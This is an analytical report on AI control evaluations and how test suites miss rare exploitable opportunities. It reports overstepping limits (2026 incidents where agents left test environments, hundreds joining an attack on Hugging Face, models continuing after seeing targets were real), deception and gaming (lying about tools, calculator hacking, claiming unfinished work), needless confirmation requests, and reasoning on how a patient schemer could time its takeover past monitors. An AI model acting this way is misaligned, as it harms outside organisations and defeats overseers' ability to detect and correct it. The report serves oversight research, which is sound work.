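A model that acts at once in an ordinary episode succeeds 1% of the time. Waiting for a rare opportunity is better whenever h, the chance per episode that the model loses the ability to keep waiting, is less than 89 times r, the chance that an episode offers such an opportunity. If opportunities come once in 100,000 episodes, waiting is better as long as the model can expect more than about 1,100 further episodes across all its copies. At 4 million episodes a month, that is about 12 minutes of traffic.

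Replacing models frequently can protect a laboratory from the rarest opportunities but does almost nothing about those that come up every day. Anthropic's most capable model in April 2026 was Mythos Preview. By mid-July it was an internal model called Model 2, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the company's August risk report. If a model lasts three months on average, or 12 million episodes, it has only about an 11% chance of meeting an opportunity that occurs once in 100 million episodes. These calculations assume a model that cares only about succeeding once, and there is little direct evidence of how real models would decide whether to wait.

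### Whether to expect such a model

Carlsmith's main argument for expecting schemers starts from the possibility that performing well in training is a good way to gain power later. If so, a very wide variety of goals would motivate a model to perform well, whereas the other goals that fit good performance are much more specific. Training could therefore produce a schemer in many ways. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understands its situation, if developers train it on long, varied, real-world tasks with the standard methods of the time.

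His paperclip example shows why a small chance of success might be enough to make a model wait. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible could make perhaps a dozen during training before its developers caught and modified it. If it behaved well and later took control, it could make 10⁷⁰. Even if it thought a takeover was very unlikely to succeed, it would expect more paperclips from waiting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly concludes that a sufficiently capable AI with a long enough time horizon will choose to confront humans by default unless strong alignment or institutional measures prevent it.

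Both arguments depend heavily on what kind of goal the model has. A model that wanted to make at least one paperclip would have little reason to pass up making a dozen now for a small chance at control of the world. Carlsmith also doubted that good behaviour in training would protect a model's goals, because training might keep changing them anyway. A scheming model also has to keep checking for opportunities and working out whether they are genuine, which could hurt the performance that training rewards. Developers may be able to increase that burden, for instance by making real opportunities harder to tell from traps.

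Hägele and colleagues argue from their results that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a hidden goal. If they are right, the random model from the start of this section is the better approximation, and a laboratory can learn most of what it needs from average exploitability. Their evidence is a reason to consider deliberate waiting less likely, but it can't rule it out because they did not test for patience.

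As of October 2026, there is no public case of a model deliberately waiting for a better opportunity outside experiments built to produce such behaviour. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic reported in August that it had seen no covert misalignment in its models. This is evidence only if the company would have noticed such misalignment, so its case also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight. Anthropic had trained a model to misbehave pervasively as an experiment, and found the behaviour far from subtle. But it had become less confident in that line of argument after the summer's security incidents. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing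 such incidents.

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic also argues that a model inclined to cause harm would probably try several times, and that many of the attempts would take place where the company monitors, so it would probably detect at least one. The argument is sound for a model that fails at random or has many false alarms, but a selective model might try only once. Anthropic seems to recognise this, and uses the argument for misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. For unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, Anthropic claims only that it is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm, and relies mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely to exist.

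### A model with no plan

A model can act selectively without having waited or looked for an opportunity. Suppose a model has no lasting harmful goal and does its assigned work honestly and without pretence in every ordinary episode. But when it is struggling with a task and finds that it can change files across the whole laboratory, it uses that access to force a result and destroys other people's data.

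*AI might surprise itself by going rogue* suggests that an AI could have a latent tendency to seize power that nothing in its reasoning reveals until the right opportunity appears, much as a person might behave out of character in a completely new situation. The essay is speculative, but Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 allows for less dramatic versions. Anthropic wrote that dangerous actions could come from models that pursue harmful goals, either persistently or only in some situations, or from more innocent mistakes when the stakes are high.

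A control evaluation can't distinguish a model that is waiting for a rare opportunity from a model with no plan. Running the model on the 2,000 tasks without a red team would not help much either, because both models would produce 2,000 episodes of good work unless the suite happened to contain such an opportunity.

Other kinds of test might distinguish a waiting model from one with no plan. The waiting model has a plan even in ordinary episodes, and an investigator might find it in the model's reasoning. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic distinguished coherent misalignment, which is active in most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which only some inputs bring out. It judged that its audits gave less evidence about the narrow, context-dependent kind, and said it relied relatively more on trial use inside the company and on monitoring.

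Experiments show that particular situations can bring out behaviour that ordinary ones don't. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described frontier models that covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud in high-stakes simulations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own, but when the evaluators started it partway through a sabotage attempt, it continued it twice as often as earlier models did. These scenarios were all constructed, so they don't show how often real deployment creates similar pressures.

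Good behaviour at low stakes may not carry over to high stakes. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize* describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose between a safe, cooperative option and a gamble. Before training, the model cooperated in about 2% of situations with astronomical stakes. After training on low-stakes gambles alone, it cooperated in around 70%. The training clearly carried over, but someone who had tested the model only at low stakes could not have predicted that it would fail to cooperate in the other 30% or so.

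How much harm a model with no plan can do depends on what triggers its lapses. If the trigger is unrelated to exploitability, such as an oddly worded request, the lapses fall mostly in ordinary episodes and the safeguards stop 99% of them. The covariance is then close to zero, as it is for the random model. If wide permissions are the trigger, the lapses fall in the same 20 episodes that a patient schemer would choose, and 18 of them can be expected to succeed. Anthropic thought there might be some reason to expect such a correlation between good opportunities and the inclination to use them. It also noted that, for threats such as undermining important research, most of the harm might come from a few rare opportunities with unusually large effects.

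## How test suites are built and what they leave out

So far we have assumed that the 2,000-task suite is a random sample of deployment, but real suites seldom are. Evaluators write tasks by hand, have a model generate them, or adapt them from work that people or agents have already done. Each method favours some situations over others. A suite could therefore lack an opportunity like the chart job with leftover permissions because of how the evaluators made their tasks.

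### Tasks written by hand

Writing a control task by hand is slow. An author has to think of a situation, build the files, tools and permissions that go with it, and decide in advance what would count as a successful harmful action. The finished task may not stay useful, because, as Anthropic points out, an evaluation can leak into the training data of later models or stop testing anything interesting as models improve.

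Hand-built suites therefore tend to be small. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) lists several public ones. A testbed for covert sabotage has 17 environments, a stealth suite by Phuong and colleagues has five tests, and a test of whether models favour particular AI companies has 110 prompts.

Authors also tend to choose short tasks because long ones take much more agent time to run. One pass through 2,000 tasks takes about 670 hours of agent time if each task lasts 20 minutes, and 32,000 hours if each lasts 16 hours. But many of the rare opportunities probably occur in long episodes, because an agent that works all day accesses more systems and collects more permissions than one that fixes a chart.

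The author also needs to be able to grade the result. Authors write fewer tasks in which a red team could spoil a research result in a way that would mislead the laboratory six months later, because that is much harder to check than an easy case such as whether the red team deleted a file it should not have touched.

Test authors also usually make sure that the assigned work is possible. If a server in the test environment is down, a careful author treats this as a mistake and fixes it. Nobody removes broken tasks from deployment, and several of the 2026 incidents described below began when a model could not reach its intended target.

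Finally, test writers have to know that a situation can arise before they can test for it. The people who know that storage migrations sometimes leave sessions with wide permissions are likely to be infrastructure engineers, who may never have spoken to the test writers.

### Tasks generated by a model

A model can write tasks much faster. One well-documented example is Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool in which an "auditor" model plays the user and simulates the tools, and a "judge" model scores the tested model's behavior. Petri is an alignment evaluation because it measures a model's own inclination to misbehave, but the same method can produce situations for a red team. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes software built on Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company.

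The first release of Petri included 111 seed instructions, each a short description of a scenario and how to test it. Anthropic ran 14 models on all of them with five different auditors, which produced 555 transcripts per model. Five judges scored each transcript, so each model received 2,775 scores, all based on the same 111 scenarios. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variants of a scenario that a person had supplied. Later models may well be more inventive, but Anthropic was still extending the library in January 2026, when it added 70 scenarios.

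Variants therefore help with unsampled opportunities but do much less for unmodelled ones.

Bloom, the tool that Gupta and colleagues built, leaves more of the work to a model. A researcher describes a behaviour, and the model proposes scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and scores the results. The team produced tests for four behaviours in only a few days, with 100 runs in each suite.

The choice of generator affects what a suite contains. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write politically themed questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, and Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. The model that ran the scenarios also affected the results. In one experiment, the researchers told a model to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. It scored only about 1 point higher than an ordinary model on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the scenarios,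 compared with about 6 points higher when other models ran them. If a laboratory relies on one generator, its whole suite will have the same blind spots.

Bloom also simulates the environment. The model running a scenario makes up each tool's response, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot capture behaviour that depends on real consequences. They also consider Bloom less suitable for checking objective facts, such as whether code works. This is a serious limitation for a control evaluation, because the result depends on whether a harmful action would really have succeeded. A simulated laboratory has also never had a storage migration, so the chart job's leftover permissions will exist only if the generator happens to include them.

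The runs are short, too. Bloom's suite for "long-horizon" sabotage gives the model 15 turns.

Generated scenarios can also look artificial. Anthropic compared messages from Petri's auditors with real chat data and found that the auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked nearly six times as many questions per message. Such habits could help a model recognise a test. For the third version of Petri, Anthropic announced an add-on called Dish, which can run tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. This should make the scenarios more convincing, but someone still has to come up with the situations to test.

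Even when a suite includes an opportunity, running each task only once may not reveal that a model sometimes takes it. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave consistent results, but results for those in the middle could change from one run to the next.

### Tasks adapted from past work

Evaluators who adapt real work depend less on imagination. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, by filtering about 90,000 code changes proposed to 12 open-source projects. They kept the ones that fixed a reported problem and came with tests that could confirm the fix, provided that everything still ran. This left 2,294 tasks, or about 2.5%.

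SWE-bench measures capability, but evaluators building a control suite from a laboratory's past jobs would have to apply similar filters. They would keep jobs that they could grade and that still worked in a copy of the original environment. They would lose most jobs that someone abandoned halfway or that depended on a system the laboratory has since replaced.

To make a copied job safe, the evaluators would also remove passwords, live connections and access to anything valuable. For the chart job, that would probably include the leftover permissions. The suite would then contain the job that was exploitable in deployment, but only as an ordinary request to fix a date format. Rerunning recorded traffic in bulk avoids some of this selection, but it too covers only situations that have already occurred.

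### Measuring coverage

Evaluators can look for gaps by listing the attributes in which episodes differ and checking which combinations the suite contains. If they choose five attributes (the kind of work, the permissions, the tools, the accessible data and the length of the episode) and give each ten possible values, there are 100,000 combinations. A suite of 2,000 tasks can cover at most 2% of them.

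Software testers often aim for a more modest target called pairwise coverage, in which every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of each other attribute. In this example, about 120 well-chosen tasks are enough. The chart job is unusual only in pairing trivial work with permissions across the whole laboratory, so a suite that covered all pairs would include something similar. But this works only if the evaluators included permissions in their list of attributes.

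Measuring a suite's variety is a poor substitute for measuring how much of deployment it represents. Bloom can have a model rate how diverse a suite is, and Gupta and colleagues found that the ratings closely followed the diversity they had set, but such a rating only compares the scenarios with one another.

### The Good–Turing estimate

It is possible to estimate how much of deployment belongs to types that a sample has missed, without knowing what those types are. The method grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It needs only the number of episodes in the sample, n, and the number that are the only one of their type, f₁. The share of future episodes that will be of types not in the sample is then about

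f₁ / n.

This is because a sampled episode's type is missing from the rest of the sample exactly when the episode is the only one of its type. So f₁/n is the fraction of sampled deployment episodes that would have been new to the rest of the sample, which is almost the same as the chance that the next episode will be new to the whole sample.

If 60 of 2,000 sampled tasks are of a type seen only once, the estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%. In a deployment of 2 million episodes, about 60,000 would be of types that the sample does not contain. There is some uncertainty from chance. If a further 30 types appeared exactly twice (f₂ = 30), the usual 95% margin is

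1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n) / n ≈ 1.1 percentage points,

so the true number is probably between about 39,000 and 81,000.

By the rule of three, any type that made up more than 0.15% of deployment would probably have appeared in the sample. The 60,000 episodes are therefore likely to be spread over at least 20 types, and perhaps thousands.

We can use the same counts to estimate what a larger sample would add. Suppose about 60 types appear once (f₁), 30 twice (f₂), 20 three times (f₃), and so on in that pattern. Good and Toulmin (1956) showed that the expected number of new types from doubling the sample is f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − …, or about 42 here. The share of deployment in unseen types would fall by half, to 1.5%. The formula quickly becomes unreliable beyond a doubling, and going from 2,000 tasks to 2 million episodes is a thousandfold increase.

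The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. The evaluators could sort the same 2,000 tasks in several ways, as in this invented example:

| What defines a type | Tasks that are the only one of their type | Estimated episodes of unseen types in 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all tasks are one type) | 0 | 0 |
| The kind of work | 4 | 4,000 |
| The kind of work, permissions and tools | 60 | 60,000 |
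| Every detail of the episode | 2,000 | 2 million |

Evaluators should define the types of job before they look at the results. If they define types only by the kind of work, a chart job with leftover permissions belongs to the same type as hundreds of harmless chart jobs, and they will count it as already seen in their estimate.

The tasks must also be a random sample of deployment tasks. The estimate can be absurd for a suite that evaluators made themselves. For example, one of Bloom's settings produces 50 tasks from ten scenarios plus four variants of each. If each scenario counts as a type, every type appears five times, so f₁ is zero and the formula implies that the suite has missed nothing.

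Even a sound estimate of how many episodes belong to unseen types doesn't measure how dangerous those episodes are. All 60,000 could be harmless, such as requests in a rarely used programming language, while the few exploitable episodes belong to familiar types. A laboratory that finds a high share of episodes of unseen types learns that its clean test results cover less of deployment than it thought, but it still has to sample more real episodes to find out what the unseen types are.

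### Software testing and self-driving cars

Böhme (2018) applied this kind of reasoning to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* compares a fuzzing campaign to an ecologist's survey. Each input is like an animal caught, and each part of the program that the input reaches is like a species. When a campaign ends without a crash, there is still some chance, which testers call the residual risk, that the next input would have exposed a bug. Testers cannot measure this risk directly, but they can estimate the chance that the next input will reach anything new. The residual risk can be no higher than that chance if every input that exposes a bug counts as reaching something new.

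The Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on exploitability only if every exploitable episode would be of a new type. This assumption is difficult for control evaluations because the definition of type must include whatever makes an episode exploitable, and evaluators who know what that is can write tasks for it directly.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) describes another problem. Many modern fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during a campaign. Estimators that assume a constant chance greatly understate the remaining risk, and an engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. The paper presents estimators that correct for this, but they are designed for fuzzing. Because the work in an AI laboratory changes quickly,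 a Good–Turing estimate made in the spring could likewise understate how often agents will meet something new in the autumn.

Koopman (2018) described the corresponding problem for self-driving cars in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. Developers often drive until something goes wrong, fix it, and drive on. This works if a modest number of surprises cause most of the trouble. It may never make a car safe enough if the surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that much of the trouble comes from a huge number of different surprises, each extremely rare.

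Suppose two laboratories each find that one episode in 1,000 involves a surprise. The first has 20 types of surprise, each occurring once in 20,000 episodes. The second has 20,000 types, each occurring once in 20 million. Both run 2 million episodes and fix every type they see. The first laboratory will see each type about 100 times and will almost certainly fix them all. The second will see fewer than 10% of its types, so its rate of surprises will fall only from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.9 in 1,000.

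The Good–Turing estimate would distinguish the two laboratories. Hardly any type of surprise will have occurred exactly once at the first, while about 1,800 will have at the second, where f₁/n correctly comes out at about 0.09%. Koopman concluded that autonomous vehicles need to handle novelty well and detect surprises so that they can stay safe while uncertain. A laboratory could similarly have an agent stop and ask a human when a job has permissions unusual for its kind. This would have protected the chart job without anyone needing to foresee the storage migration.

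### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives some idea of what unmodelled situations look like in practice. It describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional targets. The instructions said that the model had no internet access. This was false, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the environments, knew it. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations.

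Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. A random sample of 2,000 runs would have had about an 8% chance of including one. Four of the six came from the same scenario, and the other two incidents each occurred in a single run. If each incident counts as a type, the Good–Turing estimate is that about one further run in 70,000 would produce a new type. This is a rough guide at best, since the runs were not a random sample, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) does report a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the July search had missed.

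The designers had not expected the environments to be open, and apparently had not planned for broken tasks either. In the scenario that produced four of the runs, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target. In another incident, it could not reach the target at all. In the January case, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to end the exercise. It looked for other ways to finish only after those attempts failed. Three of the four incidents therefore combined an open connection with an obstacle to the assigned work. Either one alone might have been harmless, and a suite that tested them separately could have missed the problem.

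AISI was surprised in a different way during its own cyber testing of Claude Mythos 5. Its incident report concerned 122 runs in which the model had live internet access, whether or not it misbehaved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that AISI had given the model this access deliberately. The designers therefore knew about the connection but had not anticipated how the model would use it.

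In the largest incident, in July, agents taking a cyber evaluation left OpenAI's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The designers had expected the agents to be cut off from the internet and from one another. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

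This situation was rare, but once it existed, more than half of the agents took part in the attack. A single test with the same large group and the same weakness in its isolation might well have shown the behaviour. Tests on agents that really were isolated would have missed it, however many were run. The 700 agents also influenced one another, so statistically they are closer to one event than to 700.

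BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) gives OpenAI's first explanation, that the models were trying to cheat by getting the answers. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. In both accounts, they were pursuing a better result on the task they had been given.

In July, Anthropic saw no evidence that a model had pursued a goal of its own in its incidents, and considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had also identified two recurring alignment problems. Models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real and continued anyway, while an internal research model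 stopped after realising the same thing.

These findings do not establish that any model deliberately waited for an opportunity. The models behaved more like the model with no plan. The incidents also do not show how often this would happen in ordinary work. The models had instructions to attack something, which a research agent would not have. Anthropic's models also ran without the safeguards included in their public release, which the company says would have blocked what happened.

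The incidents show that several laboratories can share a blind spot. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was the outside testing firm involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The firm was not necessarily at fault in each case, but if laboratories buy their environments from the same supplier, agreement between their test results is weaker evidence than it appears.

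Some of these situations are now modelled. According to ITPro, Anthropic now requires outside testers to run evaluations without internet access, monitor them continuously, and confirm whether the tasks are impossible. Evaluators can also write tasks in which the target is missing or a supposedly closed connection is open. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Evaluators can get new test ideas from near misses like these with little effort.

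METR has agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents, so more findings may follow. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched more widely for similar cases. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is fairly strong evidence about incidents that involve the internet, but the scan would probably miss those that don't, such as the chart job with leftover permissions.

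## Replaying real deployment traffic before release

Evaluators can reuse situations that deployed models have already encountered instead of inventing new ones. OpenAI now does this before some releases with a method it calls deployment simulation, in which a new model answers messages from recorded conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series.

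Deployment simulation measures how often a model misbehaves of its own accord, so it is not a control evaluation. But evaluators could use the same recorded situations in a control suite.

### How a simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes the rest.
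2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment that resembles the real one.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A language model acting as a grader counts how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast for deployment.
5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

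A recorded conversation doesn't need to contain any misbehaviour, because it only supplies the situation in which the new model is tested. Suppose a user discusses mortgages and then asks what a loan would cost in total. The old model worked out the answer honestly. Given the same conversation up to that question, the new model might open its web browser just to do the arithmetic and then act as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking, and it first appeared with GPT-5.1.

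Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files.

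### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

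The challenging prompts missed six large changes, three of which concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed on any of the extremist-content prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without these three cases, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 of 10 large changes, against 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts.

The simulation also forecasts exact rates. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from excellent to useless:

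| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools roughly tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall sharply, but that rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate too low by a factor of about three.

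The simulation was more accurate than the simple assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8. However, selecting these categories favours the simulation, because assuming no change must be wrong by at least that factor in every one of them. A laboratory also can't know before the release which categories will change this much.

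Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. They then found two mistakes. One had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. The other, a copying error, gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse.

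The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against the previous model's rates and 0.13 against the challenging prompts). The April forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but correcting the mistakes weakened this to p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the final result as confirmatory. The evidence that the simulation beats the challenging prompts is encouraging but not strong, and there is no evidence that it is better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

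### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write r(X→Y) for the rate of a misbehaviour when model X answers in conversations recorded with model Y, and r(X) for X's real rate. Then

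r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the forecast error. The first factor on the right changes only the conversations, so it measures the shift in what users ask. The second factor holds the model and the mix of conversations fixed, so any difference comes from the environment.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspected that the main fault was a technical difference between the simulation software and the software behind ChatGPT, and has since fixed it.

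Conversations shifted less than one might expect from one model to the next. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Williams and colleagues therefore think recent traffic may be a better source than a long historical sample. But changes to the models' instructions during the same weeks could explain some of the variation.

For control evaluations, errors in the environment are the more worrying kind. An episode is often exploitable because of a detail of the environment, such as which files an agent can change, and that detail may never appear in the conversation.

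### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agent sessions are much harder to replay than chats. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which may read or modify files, databases or services that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems is also unsafe.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would plausibly have returned. They tested it on about 120,000 Codex jobs by OpenAI employees, drawn from those for which OpenAI still had the complete state of the code. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator four aids:

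- the original run, so that a repeated command gets its original result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands that need nothing from outside;
- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only access to network services.

The original run is useful partly because it records failures, such as a service that was briefly down. Unexpected failures like this often lead models to misbehave, as in several of the 2026 incidents.

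To check the realism of the simulations, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 two endings of the same job, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A stronger judge might still spot differences. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own jobs with GPT-5.4, and it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

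OpenAI has used this approach for actual releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a replay of internal coding jobs in which a monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways such as ignoring a user's limits on which code to change. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

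At the earlier estimate of 4 million jobs a month for OpenAI's internal agents, even a rate of 0.01% comes to about 400 cases of level 3 a month. If the GPT-5.5 replay was about as large as the 120,000-job experiment, then by the rule of three, level 4 could occur as often as once in 40,000 jobs, or about 100 times a month.

### Whether a replay looks like a test

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model could recognise their replays as tests. They gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 the full record of a run and asked them to classify it as a test or real use. The copies classified between 98.9% and 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but did so for only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In many of the real conversations misclassified as tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help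 with schoolwork.

The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated for alignment. It did so in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the rate was lower in replays than in real use because tool errors and other surprises tend to prompt such thoughts.

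This is a large improvement on traditional tests, but the close match is an average over hundreds of thousands of mostly ordinary chats. It doesn't establish that a model would be fooled in the few episodes where it had the most to gain from checking whether it was being tested. For instance, an agent might notice that a tool is simulated when it tries something the original agent never did.

### Public conversations as a substitute

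Outside researchers can't replay private traffic, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

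Williams and colleagues gave their graders the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Without it, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes the limits of using public chats in place of deployment traffic. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Prediction errors were much larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. GPT-5.1 did show calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to its real rate, even though the conversations were at least a year older than the model.

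Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat prompts. For the 11 models with both scores, the ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating high-stakes scenarios. The researchers were unsure why. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. If the second explanation is right, a good average score on high-stakes scenarios is weaker evidence about rare, serious failures than it seems.

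### How rare a behaviour the audit can find

After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI audited about 700,000 real responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. To work out what this rules out, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would always notice a new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times. They allowed for up to 10 such behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so the chance of missing each one had to be at most 0.5%. The detection threshold is the lowest frequency at which

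P(fewer than 10 appearances in 700,000 responses) ≤ 0.005.

To reach 10 appearances this reliably, a behaviour has to appear about 20 times on average. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or 1 in 35,000. Below it, the chance of detection falls quickly:

| True frequency | Average appearances in 700,000 | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 10 | Average in 2 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
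| 1 in 35,000 | 20 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 57 |
| 1 in 70,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 54% | 29 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 99.9% | 17% | 20 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 3.5 | 97% | 0.3% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.07 | 7% | about 0 | 0.2 |

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses will almost certainly be in the sample, but it will probably not appear often enough for the audit to detect it reliably. If a single case were enough to detect a new behaviour, the threshold would be about 1 in 132,000. Better auditing could therefore detect behaviours almost four times rarer with the same traffic.

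These figures describe an audit after release, when OpenAI had more data. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. By the same standard, an audit that generated one new response per conversation would have a threshold of 1 in 10,000. A behaviour at that frequency would occur 200 times in 2 million episodes. OpenAI warns that the method, as used in these experiments, can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

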